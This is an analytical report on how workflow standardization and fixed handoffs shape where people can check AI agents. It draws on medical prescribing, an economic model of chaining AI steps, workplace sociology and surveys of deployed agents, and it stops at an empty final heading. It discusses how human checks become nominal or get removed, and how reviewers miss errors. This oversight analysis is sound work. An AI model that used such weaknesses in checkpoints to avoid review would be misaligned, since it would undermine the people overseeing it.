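# How Existing Workflow Standardization Shapes Where People Can Oversee AI Agents

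## Workflows, handoffs and checkpoints

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or software to carry out several steps towards a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Organizations that use agents generally want a person to be able to catch an agent's mistake before it does harm. An obvious place for that person is where work already passes from one employee or system to another. It is less clear how far the safe use of agents depends on these handoffs, or what happens to human checks in work that has few of them. Two ordinary medical tasks, both much older than AI agents, show the problem.

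### A repeat prescription and a hospital discharge

A repeat prescription is one that a doctor's practice issues without a new consultation. According to *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies*, repeats account for about three quarters of the drugs that British doctors prescribe, and 4.9% of repeats contain an error. For *Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing*, Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2011) spent 395 hours watching staff in four urban practices. When a patient asks for more of a drug, a receptionist finds it on the patient's electronic list of repeat drugs, prints the prescription and leaves it for a doctor to sign. A pharmacist then dispenses the drug.

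Suppose an AI agent did the receptionist's part (a pilot in Utah goes further and has an agent renew prescriptions). If the agent picked the wrong dose, the doctor could notice before signing, and the pharmacist could notice before handing over the tablets. Each would have a single document showing a drug, a dose and a name, and nothing would happen until they acted.

Hospital discharge looks quite different. Waring, Marshall and colleagues (2014), in *An ethnographic study of knowledge sharing across the boundaries between care processes*, followed stroke and hip-fracture patients in two English health-care systems, with over 180 hours of observation and 169 interviews. They describe discharge as a series of "situations": ward rounds, gatherings at a whiteboard, weekly team meetings, talks with relatives during visiting hours, phone calls to nursing homes, and faxes to social services. While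 washing or feeding a patient, care assistants learn that he has trouble using the toilet, and pass it on. In *Exploring person‐centred fundamental nursing care in hospital wards*, nurses who happened to meet in the hallway checked whether they were on schedule. In the Norwegian ward studied in *Discharge processes and medicines communication from the patient perspective*, patients had a median of ten encounters with four different professionals on their last day, and no two discharges ran the same way.

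Suppose an agent collected all these messages, wrote the discharge plan and made the bookings, but wrongly concluded that the patient could manage the stairs at home. Nobody is specifically asked to accept or reject that conclusion. The occupational therapist who had asked about the stairs might stop the plan if she saw it, and the patient's daughter might if somebody rang her. The weekly team meeting comes closest to a fixed checkpoint, but at one of the hip-fracture units the nurse in charge quickly closed off discussion when therapists offered information.

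Both examples, though, mix standardized and irregular work. More than half of the prescription requests that Swinglehurst and colleagues observed were exceptions, which the standard procedure does not cover, because the drug was missing from the list or the patient wanted it at another dose or at the wrong time. Some parts of discharge, meanwhile, are quite rigid. English hospitals send the local authority one form to request a social care assessment and another to confirm that the patient is ready to leave, and ward clerks book ambulances through a standard system. Regularity varies from step to step, so a label like "prescribing" or "hospital work" is too broad for working out where a check could go.

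### What an organization can fix in advance

A workflow is the sequence of steps by which an organization gets a recurring piece of work done. In an irregular workflow, the steps, their order or the people responsible vary from case to case, and staff partly decide them as they go. Standardization means fixing in advance how people do a step, what the step must produce, or what training the person doing it must have. These three options come from *Structure in 5's* (Mintzberg, 1980), a synthesis of research on how organizations divide and coordinate work. A person checking the work has very different things to look at under each option.

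When an organization standardizes work processes through rules, work orders and instructions, a checker can compare what somebody did with what the rules prescribe. This requires a record of the steps, such as a log of the agent's actions. The comparison can miss errors, because an agent can follow every rule and still get a case wrong if a rule does not fit it.

Standardizing outputs means specifying the result, such as drilled holes two centimetres across, one of Mintzberg's examples. An inspector can measure the hole without knowing how it was drilled, which makes this the most convenient arrangement for someone checking an agent. But the inspector learns nothing about anything the specification leaves out.

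Standardization of skills works through training, usually before the person starts the job. Hospitals rely on it when they let a surgeon decide how to operate. Someone checking an individual case then has little to review except the surgeon's judgment, and needs similar training to assess it. If an agent takes over such work, the hospital also can't rely on that training, because the agent never went through it. Test scores might substitute for a qualification, but somebody would have to show that they predict performance on the ward.

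Mintzberg adds two ways of coordinating work that involve no standardization. In direct supervision, one person gives others specific orders. In mutual adjustment, people coordinate by talking informally, as in the hospital corridor. These conversations can carry information that forms miss. Staff in *Delivering exceptionally safe transitions of care to older people* considered informal communication the key to sharing nuanced information about a patient, but their organizations had few mechanisms to support it. Mutual adjustment is the worst case for a checker, because there may be no record to examine once the conversation ends.

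Mintzberg separates planning, which specifies the result of a particular action beforehand, from performance control, which measures the results of a whole position or unit afterwards, such as a division's sales growth over a quarter. Checks on agents also differ in timing. At a review checkpoint, a person must examine work before it proceeds or takes effect. An audit checkpoint is an examination of finished work or its records after the work has taken effect. The doctor's signature is a review checkpoint, and a search through last year's prescriptions would be an audit. The audit might reveal that an agent systematically doubles one drug's dose, which a doctor looking at one prescription at a time could miss, but patients would already have taken the tablets.

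A step can also have fixed inputs and outputs while the work inside it varies a lot. In one practice, a receptionist received a request for tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that appeared neither on the patient's repeat list nor among her past drugs. The patient had stapled an empty box to the form, and from its hospital pharmacy label the receptionist inferred that the hospital had started the treatment. The receptionist issued the prescription and put it on the pile, confident that the doctor would sign. The inference may well have been right, but a doctor who inspected only the prescription could not tell whether it came from the approved list or from an empty box. Agents are prone to the same problem, since they may take a different route each time from the same kind of request to the same kind of form. More of the work is hidden in an AI chain, a run of consecutive steps done by AI in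 which a person checks only the last result.

### What a fixed handoff gives a checker

A fixed handoff is a point where work passes in a known form, at a known time, to a known person or system. It can give overseers a pause, a defined object to inspect, a criterion for judging it, a responsible person and a record.

For the prescription, the pause is the wait for a signature and the object is the sheet of paper. One practice promised to complete routine requests within 48 hours, and the unsigned sheet could do no harm in that time. When a nurse answers a question in the hallway, the answer takes effect almost immediately.

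A medical handover involves responsibility as well as information. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* uses Cohen and colleagues' definition of a handover as an exchange of information about a patient that accompanies a transfer of control or responsibility. Nurses are legally accountable for passing on the essential information, according to *The influence of nursing handover on nurses' mental health*. In practice, staff may also take on responsibility that nobody formally gave them. Some receptionists in the prescribing study believed that doctors did not check prescriptions thoroughly before signing, so they made their own safety checks, such as looking up a patient's last blood pressure reading.

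The repeat list gives the checker a criterion for what counts as wrong in ordinary requests. One practice had a protocol for the rest, which sorted requests into green, yellow and red and required receptionists to refer anything they were unsure about to a doctor on a special form. If an agent did the receptionist's job, this would be escalation, meaning that the agent passes a case to a person because a rule or its own uncertainty calls for it. Another practice sent every exception, about half of all requests, to a doctor by electronic message. In a third, which had no agreed channel, receptionists stuck notes reading "OK to give?" on the prescriptions. These notes did not show the doctor what the receptionist had already tried.

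Records can be patchy even at a formal transfer. Of the nine discharges in *Breakdown in informational continuity of care during hospitalization of older home-living patients*, six had both a written note and a verbal report, two had only a note, and one had only a verbal report, which would leave an auditor with no discharge note to start from. The notes ranged from 112 to 818 words.

Organizations can also create new handoffs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the system show human overseers a readable summary of each handoff between agents, including the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes checkpoints that designers specify in advance for certain actions, and reviews that the coordinating software requests while agents are running, for instance because costs are mounting or behaviour looks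 unusual. Requesting a review during a run creates a pause without needing an existing handoff, but the organization still has to find someone who is free to answer and has some basis for saying no.

A checkpoint can have all five elements and still do nothing. When the computer at the practices prompted a drug review, most doctors tended to enter the code for a completed review whether or not they had actively discussed the drugs with the patient. This is close to a pure nominal check, a checkpoint that people carry out on paper but that seldom finds or stops an error. A workaround, an informal way of getting past a prescribed step that does not fit the case, can look similar from outside. Receptionists at one practice usually pressed the return key to dismiss the warning that a patient was overusing a drug, but they all said, independently, that they would act if the figure went above 175%.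 They had replaced the software's threshold with their own, which may have been sensible, but no protocol recorded it.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The idea that agents are safe mainly where fixed handoffs exist contains at least four claims:

1. Organizations deploy agents mainly at fixed handoffs.
2. They place human checks at those handoffs.
3. The checks there catch errors.
4. In irregular workflows, checks move elsewhere, weaken or vanish.

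Any of these claims could be true without the others. A company might deploy agents throughout its irregular work and check them only when an invoice goes out, which would make the second claim true and the first false. Or it might put a reviewer at every handoff, and the reviewers might not catch any problems.

The third claim is the hardest to test because it requires knowing about errors that reviewers missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which uses "handoff" to mean delegating review itself to AI, suggests planting flaws and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a sample of finished workflows and identify where someone could have intervened, then scoring their accuracy. Evidence of either kind from real workplaces is scarce. *Human oversight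 of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most discourse on overseeing AI is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

The fourth claim needs a careful definition of loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and it lists monitoring and batch review alongside approval as forms of oversight. So a manager who stops approving each step and instead inspects the day's results every evening has moved the check to a later point. Whether the check is also weaker depends on which errors she can still catch and which actions she can still undo.

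### Rival explanations

Even if the first three claims are true, fixed handoffs might not be the reason, because at least four other things could produce the same pattern.

Some results are easy to verify. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the more easily someone can verify solutions to a task, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators found customers early because people can judge their output with almost no effort. It also predicts that expensive checking will not hold back deployment, because firms come under pressure to deploy agents unchecked as automation gets cheaper and verification gets more expensive. If that is right, agents will spread well beyond the places where people can check them, whether or not those places have handoffs.

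Another explanation is that some actions are easy to undo. The Singapore Consensus advises deployers to set the points of human intervention by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, not by where handoffs occur. A third is data. Work with fixed forms leaves regular records that developers can use to train and test an agent, while a corridor conversation usually leaves none. The last is legal liability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists legal compliance among the goals for which policymakers, developers and deployers have embraced human oversight. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that if organizations keep a signature mainly to make somebody legally answerable for the decision, they will keep it even when it catches no errors.

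Counting successful deployments cannot distinguish between these five explanations. The repeat prescription has a fixed handoff, but it also has a list to verify against, a period in which anyone can still cancel it, years of electronic records and a doctor who answers for the signature. A thousand successful renewal agents would therefore support all five equally. More generally, Mintzberg associates standardized work processes with simple, stable environments, and reports that outside control of an organization tends to make it more formalized. Work with fixed handoffs therefore often has other features that suit an agent, and regulation may have produced both the handoff and the check.

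The share of successful deployments that sit at fixed handoffs also has to be compared with the share of suitable jobs that have one. Suppose 80 out of 100 successful deployments sit at fixed handoffs, but 800 out of 1,000 suitable jobs have a fixed handoff. Agents have then succeeded in 10% of the jobs with one and 10% of those without, so the count doesn't support the first claim. The count also leaves out deployments that failed or were never attempted, and it may include some that only look successful because a nominal check let errors through.

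Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from customers using its models. Tool calls are the individual actions that agents take through software. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and nearly half were in software engineering. The large share in software engineering could reflect handoffs, since programmers commonly review each other's changes before merging them, but it could equally reflect automated tests, the ease of reverting code or the huge supply of public code to learn from. The sample counts actions rather than deployments, so a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times weighs far more than an agent that sends one letter. Anthropic also cannot see reviews that customers carry out later, outside their interactions with the model.

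Better evidence would come from cases that have either a fixed handoff or easily verified results, but not both. The form that requests a social care assessment is a fixed handoff, but nobody can tell from the form alone whether the patient will cope at home. Debugging may follow no regular sequence and still produce code that passes or fails a test. If reviewers catch agents' errors in debugging but miss them on the form, ease of verification explains more than the handoff does.

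## Why a firm keeps or removes a check between two steps

Checking takes a worker's time, so a firm that gives several consecutive steps to AI has to decide which results are worth checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this decision. The model assumes that a firm wants to minimize what it pays its workers, and it leaves out harm from mistakes. It therefore suggests what would happen to human checks if labour cost were the only consideration.

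### Three ways to do a step

The model treats production as a fixed sequence of steps. In a manual step, a worker does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work, and a worker writes the request and checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and nobody checks that step's output. Automated steps occur only inside an AI chain, because a person always checks the chain's last step.

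The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose she asks an AI for the report, and the AI also fetches the data and runs the analysis. These three steps form one chain, and she checks only the report.

AI completes a step correctly with probability q = α^d, where α (at most 1) is the AI's general quality and d is the step's difficulty. With α = 0.9, AI succeeds in 90% of attempts at a step of difficulty 1 and about 31% at a step of difficulty 11. The worker retries until the output is right, which takes 1/q attempts on average. If she needs time t to write one request and check one output, an augmented step takes her an average of t/q.

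A chain succeeds only if the AI gets every step in it right. The model assumes that failures are independent, so the success probabilities multiply. The worker still checks only the last output, so a chain of three steps costs

t₃ / (q₁ × q₂ × q₃)

The checking times of the first two steps don't appear in this formula. Verifying the chain takes the same time however many steps it has, but more attempts fail as the chain gets longer.

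### When a check costs more than it saves

Take two consecutive steps that AI already does, each with its own check. Together they cost t₁/q₁ + t₂/q₂. If the firm joins them into a chain, they cost t₂/(q₁ × q₂). A little algebra, which is not in the paper but follows from its cost formula, shows that the firm saves time by removing the first check whenever

t₁ > (1 − q₁) × t₂/q₂

The left side is the time it takes to check the first step once. The right side is the chance that the first step is wrong, multiplied by the time the second step usually takes. If both checks take equally long, the condition becomes q₁ + q₂ > 1. So if an AI gets the first step right 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time, the firm drops the check between them, even though only 30% of attempts at the pair then succeed.

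The bar is this low because the firm loses little in the model when the AI fails. Each attempt uses only the worker's time, an assumption Demirer and colleagues justify by pointing to flat-rate subscriptions. If the firm paid for each attempt, or waited an hour for it, catching a mistake early would be worth more. They also assume that a report takes equally long to check whether the AI only wrote it from a colleague's analysis or also did the analysis. They acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check, but argue that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra cost of checking a step is less than the cost of handling that step on its own.

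Their main example has three steps, with times in arbitrary units:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check one AI attempt | AI success probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |

If the firm judges each step separately, a person does the first two steps and AI does the third. The first step costs 25 by hand and 26.3 with AI, the second costs 6 by hand and 11.7 with AI, and the third costs 8 by hand and 4.4 with AI, so the total cost is 35.4. If the firm chains all three steps, the cost is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6.

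The firm now uses AI for a step at which AI fails 70% of the time, and almost three quarters of the attempts at the whole chain fail. It accepts this because the chain spares a person the first step, which would take about 25 units either to do or to check. The second step is included only because it connects the first step to the third. Chaining only the second and third steps would cost 14.8, more than the 10.4 they cost separately. Demirer and colleagues prove more generally that, however much better a person is than AI at a step, there are neighbouring steps that would make it cheapest to give that step to AI.

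A firm saves most when the step it chains without a separate check is slow to do by hand and slow to check. This is worrying for oversight because slow checking is often a sign that mistakes are hard to see. In the example, the firm could have chained the first two steps, checked the result, and then checked the third step separately. By the same formulas, this would cost 16.7 units. A cost-minimizing firm removes the extra check to save 1.1 units, or about 7%.

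The order of the steps matters too. In another example, the firm has two steps that are easy for AI (8 by hand, 6 to check, success probability 0.7) and two that are hard (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, success probability 0.3). If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, because even an easy step costs 8.6 when AI does it on its own. The total is 28. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do both in one chain for 12.2 instead of 16 by hand, and the total falls to 24.2. The firm then uses AI for two of the same four steps and has one human check.

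This gives firms a reason to rearrange their work. Peyman Shahidi, one of the five economists, told MIT Sloan that the question is how to redesign a workflow to be more "AI-friendly", not how to introduce AI into an existing one. Such a redesign could remove handoffs that people had been using as checkpoints, perhaps without documenting that use.

### Handoffs between workers

So far the division of work into jobs has been fixed, but in the long-run version of the model, the firm also chooses where one worker's job ends and the next begins. Splitting a job saves wages, since each worker needs fewer skills, but passing on the work takes time. It takes less time at what Demirer and colleagues call "natural seams", where the work has reached a self-contained result such as a finished design or a signed-off specification. Elsewhere, the next worker has to reconstruct what the previous one was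 thinking.

A natural seam is close to a fixed handoff. In the model, every job ends with a step that a person has either done or checked, so AI output never passes from one worker to another unseen. The model therefore places human checks at handoffs by definition, which is not evidence that real firms do the same. The firm in the model can also move or remove the handoffs.

The model doesn't determine whether AI would lead to more or fewer handoffs. AI reduces the skill and time that tasks require, which favours broader jobs with fewer handoffs. But it also makes handoffs easier, for example by summarizing what the last worker did, which favours having more of them.

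The effect on skill is clearer, because a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. After reorganizing, the firm in the data example still needs somebody who can judge the report, but it has no reason to pay for somebody who can tell whether the AI fetched the right data. If it later wanted to restore the intermediate check, it might have nobody left who could do it.

### Evidence that AI use comes in runs

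Demirer and colleagues test three predictions on two datasets. One is O\*NET, a US database that breaks 872 occupations into nearly 18,000 tasks. Human raters had labelled the tasks that a language model could speed up substantially. Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to the same tasks, and these matches indicate which tasks people actually use AI for. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the economists had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in a plausible order.

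The other dataset, the American Productivity & Quality Center's Process Classification Framework, covers business processes such as procurement and order management. Practitioners recorded the order of its 13,482 steps. It has no information about AI, so the economists copied labels from the most similar O\*NET task. They found a close enough match for only 15% of the steps and treated the rest as having no AI use.

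The first prediction is that steps done by AI tend to follow one another in runs. In O\*NET, the average run was 1.45 tasks long, longer than when the economists shuffled the tasks at random. In the business processes, the average was 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 after shuffling. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance, but most runs were a single step.

The second prediction is that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring steps. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations, the economists found that AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task for each neighbouring task it did. The figure fell to between 4 and 6 points after they allowed for differences between groups of occupations or types of task, which is still sizeable given that AI did only 13% of all tasks. Tasks two positions away made no clear difference after these adjustments.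 The business-process data had too few comparable steps for this test.

The third prediction is that firms use less AI where the suitable steps are scattered. The economists found no detectable effect in the O\*NET data. In the business processes, when scatter was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. This estimate stayed negative but varied widely, from −0.11 to −0.63, when the economists changed how similar two descriptions had to be before they copied a label.

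A language model ordered the O\*NET tasks, which is an obvious weakness. It might have put similar tasks next to each other, and since people tend to use AI for similar tasks, that could produce runs on its own. To test the method, the economists gave GPT-5-mini shuffled business processes whose order they knew. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and got the full sequence right in 24% of cases. It did about as well on logs of work that organizations had carried out, though in one log of travel expenses it put "Request Payment" first when it was the second-to-last step. The first result doesn't depend on the language model, because the runs also appeared in the business processes, where people had set the order, though the second result does.

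A bigger problem for studying oversight is that neither dataset records checks. The tests count any use of AI, whether or not a person reviewed it, so the "chains" in the data could be steps that somebody checked one by one. Conversations about neighbouring tasks may even come from different people at different firms. When the economists looked only at tasks that Anthropic had labelled as automated, the neighbour effect shrank and was often no longer statistically significant. Even that label reflects how people phrased their requests, not whether they read the answers. The conversations also come from a chatbot in 2025 or earlier, when agents were much less capable of long tasks than they are now. So there is fair evidence that AI use clusters within workflows, but hardly any yet that firms remove the checks inside those clusters.

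### What happens when the reviewer misses errors

The worker in the model recognizes every failure and retries until the output is right, so a longer chain can waste her time but can't lower the quality of what she accepts. This assumption does no harm in a theory of labour costs, but it makes the model unsuitable as a theory of safety because it rules out failures that the worker misses.

Demirer and colleagues don't model imperfect checks, so the calculations below are an addition to their work. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, and m the share of failures that the reviewer accepts by mistake. Assume that she accepts all correct work and sends back every failure she notices. Of all attempts, a share p is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)m is wrong and accepted. The wrong share of accepted work is therefore

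(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

Suppose the reviewer misses one failure in ten. This rate is only illustrative; experiments with human reviewers give measured rates. If she checks only the third step of the earlier example, p is 0.9, so out of 1,000 attempts, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. She accepts 10 of the wrong ones, so about 1% of what she accepts is wrong.

For the three-step chain, p is 0.2565, so out of 1,000 attempts about 257 are right and 743 are wrong. If she checks them all, she accepts 74 of the wrong ones. Now 22% of what she accepts is wrong, although she is as careful as before. To get back to 1%, she could miss only about one failure in 260.

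The firm might not notice, because missed errors make the chain look more efficient. Every failure that the reviewer waves through saves another attempt:

| Share of failures the reviewer misses | Average time per accepted result | Wrong share of accepted results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.6 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 59% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 74% |

The last row is a purely nominal check. A firm that measured only working time would conclude that it had found its best reviewer.

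Better AI can also temporarily increase the share of accepted work that is wrong. In a two-step example from the paper, a person does a hard step and AI does an easy one until α reaches about 0.92, when it becomes cheaper to have AI do both in a chain. An attempt at the chain then succeeds only about 38% of the time. If the reviewer misses a tenth of failures and the person made no mistakes on the hard step, the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from just under 1% to about 14% at the switch. It returns to its old level only when α reaches about 0.993. Tracking only the AI's quality would miss this rise in errors, because that quality improves throughout.

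Three of the simplifications in this calculation are questionable. The first is that m is the same for every mistake. A reviewer who reads a report may have no way to notice that the AI used last year's data, but she would have seen the date at once if she had looked at the data itself. An intermediate check can therefore catch errors that even a careful final review would miss. This would make long chains worse than the table shows.

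The calculation also treats each retry as independent, but the AI gets some exceptional cases wrong every time. If the reviewer keeps sending such a case back and misses one failure in ten, she will accept a wrong answer after ten attempts on average. Real reviewers would presumably give up sooner and do the work themselves. A firm can make this a rule, for example by having the agent escalate a case after two rejections. The model cannot include such a rule because it assigns whole steps, not individual cases, to people or AI.

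Finally, wrong results cost the firm nothing in this calculation. Suppose instead that each one costs a fixed amount. If a tenth of failures are missed, the chain in the three-step example saves about 23 units compared with leaving the first two steps to a person, but raises the share of wrong results by about 21 percentage points. The chain therefore remains cheaper until a wrong result costs about 109 units, nearly three times the 39 units needed to do all three steps by hand.

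For a prescription, the harm from a wrong result could easily exceed that. But the patient suffers most of it, and the firm counts only the part it bears through lawsuits, lost customers or fines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues more generally that competitive markets systematically under-price verification. If so, cost-minimizing firms will remove some checks that would be worth keeping if everyone's losses were counted.

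### The work that procedures leave out

The model starts from a list of steps. Sociologists who study workplaces doubt that such lists describe what people do, and their doubts are relevant to what a firm loses when it joins two steps.

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) examines the accounting office of a large corporation, where Suchman recorded staff at work in 1979. The office followed a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers. It received and filed a copy of each purchase order. The receiving department ticked off the goods as they arrived and sent over its own copy. When the supplier's invoice came, a clerk compared the three documents, checking prices, quantities and tax. If everything agreed, the office prepared the payment and then filed the documents behind a copy of the cheque. The comparison is about as good a checkpoint as office work offers, because the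 work pauses there and the clerk has three documents to inspect and a clear criterion.

Then an overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. All eight items had arrived, and the supplier said this was the last invoice, but the files showed payment only for items 3 and 8. After a long search, the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was the second page of a document whose first page was missing. The $117 of tax on it was also too much for the goods listed on that page. She concluded that items 1, 2, 4 and 5 had been on the missing page, and that the company had already paid for them. Her supervisor told her to call the supplier and offer to pay the overdue invoice in exchange for the first page.

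Suchman reports that in such cases staff pay as though the record were complete and fill in the missing documents afterwards. She sees the smooth procedure as an outcome that staff work towards ("it is not the work itself"), so she doesn't regard this as faking. But an auditor might find much the same papers in the finished file as in a case that had gone smoothly, with no trace of the reasoning about the tax.

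Suchman also thought fully automating such work was neither possible nor desirable. The claim that it is impossible now looks dated, since an agent could plausibly search the files, notice the odd tax figure and write to the supplier. Her case still raises two problems for oversight. A firm that estimates the AI's success rate from orders that went smoothly learns little about how often it succeeds on orders like this one. As with the tamoxifen prescription, a reviewer who saw only the final documents would also miss the inference behind them.

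Suchman generalized the point in her later *Plans and Situated Actions*. She argued that plans derive from situated action, which consists of ad hoc responses to other people and to the circumstances of the moment. She compared a plan to a map, which doesn't control how the traveller moves (quoted in Svein's 2023 lecture notes, *Planer og situert handling*).

In *The Articulation of Project Work*, the sociologist Strauss (1988) uses the term "articulation work" for what people do to make separate tasks fit together. Some of it is explicit, as when a firm appoints a coordinator. Much of it is implicit, and his example is the secretaries who coordinate research projects though nobody assigned them that job. He argues that unexpected events disrupt even familiar projects with experienced teams, and that a task done by one person usually still requires some interaction before and after it.

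In the economic model, this interaction is handoff time and purely a cost. But a colleague who has to be told what an order is for may ask why it is ten times the usual size. When a firm merges the steps before and after such a conversation into a chain, it saves the handoff time but removes the colleague's chance to ask. Because no procedure listed the question as a check, the firm's count of its checkpoints would not change.

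Strauss also cites Leigh Star's study of an artificial intelligence research programme in the 1980s. Researchers would take a problem out of the main project, work on it alone for a while and then "restore" it. Restoring it could become difficult when coordination was tacit and individuals had a lot of discretion. A person who receives the result of a long AI chain is in a similar position to the researchers' colleagues, except that the colleagues could talk to the researchers in the meantime.

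Sociologists have examined formal standards in this light most closely in medicine. *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) uses a classification that Stefan Timmermans developed with Marc Berg. Design standards specify the features of tools and products. Terminological standards, such as the International Classification of Diseases, keep the meaning of words consistent between places. Performance standards specify outcomes, such as the highest acceptable complication rate for an operation. Procedural standards specify the steps to take under given conditions.

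Procedural and performance standards support much the same checks as Mintzberg's standardized processes and outputs. Terminological standards matter for any handoff, because even a complete form is useless if the sender and recipient read it differently. Timmermans and Epstein mention the $125 million Mars orbiter that NASA lost in 1999 because of a mismatch between metric and imperial units.

They also argue that a standard works only within a suitable physical and cultural infrastructure. Timmermans and Berg call this "local universality", meaning that a protocol can apply everywhere only because people adapt it to each place. Enticott (2012) found the same in the testing of cattle for bovine tuberculosis. Vets replaced parts of the uniform protocol with informal practices, which kept the testing working even though it varied from place to place. The standardized procedure in this case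 is itself a check, so a firm that adds a formal check to an AI workflow may also need people who know how to make that check work.

Suchman and Strauss give good reason to expect hidden losses when a firm removes a handoff, but the size of those losses is unknown. Suchman analyses a single episode, Strauss offers a theoretical framework, and neither measures how much errors increase when unwritten work disappears. Informal practice can also weaken a check, and a vet's sensible adaptation may be hard to tell from a shortcut that misses infected animals.

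### Two opposed predictions

Standardization affects both sides of the condition for removing a check. The firm is more likely to keep the check if a fixed form makes the result quicker to inspect, which lowers t₁. It is more likely to remove the check if fixed inputs and rules make the AI more reliable, which raises q₁.

Suppose a check takes one minute, the AI gets the first step wrong 20% of the time, and an error there wastes the ten minutes spent on the next step. Skipping the check would waste two minutes on average, so the firm keeps it. Now suppose the firm standardizes the first step, which cuts the check to 30 seconds and the AI's failure rate to 4%. Skipping the check would then waste only 24 seconds on average, so the firm removes it, even though checking has become easier.

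One prediction is that standardized work keeps its human checks because it has convenient places for them, while irregular work loses them. The opposite prediction is that standardized work loses its intermediate checks first, because standardization lets a firm join steps into long chains with one person at the end. Irregular work may then keep more people involved for longer, but mainly because they still do the work themselves. The two predictions can be impossible to tell apart while AI is unreliable. As AI improves, if the forms and rules stay the same, the number of checks per case should hold steady under the first prediction but fall under the second, often in sudden drops.

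Outside rules complicate the comparison. A firm can't remove a signature that the law requires, but it can give the doctor less time for each one. Staff can also work around a compulsory check, as hospital staff have done with barcode scanners. A workflow could therefore keep the same number of checkpoints after an agent is introduced, but with much less checking. To tell the two predictions apart in regulated work, researchers would have to count the checkpoints and also measure how long people spend on each check and how many errors they miss.

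## What surveys of deployed agents show about where people step in

Firms seldom publish how long reviewers spend on each check or how many errors they miss. But the people who build agents can report whether someone set the agent's steps in advance and how far it gets before it needs a person. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked builders about both between April and November 2025.

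### Twenty teams and 86 deployed systems

Pan and colleagues interviewed engineers from 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each. Fourteen of these teams had an agent in full production and six were running a final pilot. The researchers also collected 306 online survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so most percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

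| Finding | Share | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent follows a workflow that the team laid out in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The agent can take at most four steps before it needs the user's input | 47% | 60 survey responses |
| The agent can take at most ten steps before it needs the user's input | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People help to evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
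| Another AI model helps to evaluate the output | 52% | 31 survey responses |

The step counts are weaker evidence of oversight than they look. The survey question was about "user input", which could be an approval, a missing fact or the next task. In about 8% of the deployed systems, the main user was other software rather than a person. Some of the interviewed teams also capped the number of steps to keep response times down, a reason unrelated to catching errors.

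The 74% figure also needs careful reading. Pan and colleagues asked which methods gave respondents confidence in the quality of their agent's output, and respondents could choose more than one. The human methods included expert review and red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. A team that red-teamed its agent before launch and never looked at its work again could count towards the 74%. Pan and colleagues write that deployed agents rely "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents didn't rank the methods.

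### An insurance approval and a code migration

One of the interviewed teams built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order.

A second AI model then scores how confident it is in each answer. The team escalates low-scoring answers to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones because escalation can't catch an error that the scoring model is confident about. But sampling is much better at measuring errors than at stopping them. If 100 out of 10,000 high-scoring answers are wrong and experts check 5% of the 10,000, they will see about five of the errors, and about 95 will go through. The team learns of those late, when money has been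 lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, without prescribed steps. This agent moves a company's programs to a new version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's systems where mistakes do no damage, and its changes enter the real code only after they pass automated tests. As Pan and colleagues describe it, software rather than a person performs this final check.

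These two cases come close to separating fixed handoffs from ease of verification. The insurance agent follows a fixed sequence, but its results are hard to verify. The migration agent has no fixed sequence, and tests can verify its results quickly, though its work still has to pass through a fixed point, the merge into the company's code. Since companies deployed both agents, neither feature seems strictly necessary for deployment. Pan and colleagues don't report error rates, so these cases don't show whether either agent is safe.

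Other teams relied on restricting what their agents could do, and six gave their agents read-only access. For instance, an agent that diagnoses outages writes a bug report and proposes a fix, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Withholding permission to make changes creates a new handoff from the agent to the engineer.

### What the survey can't settle

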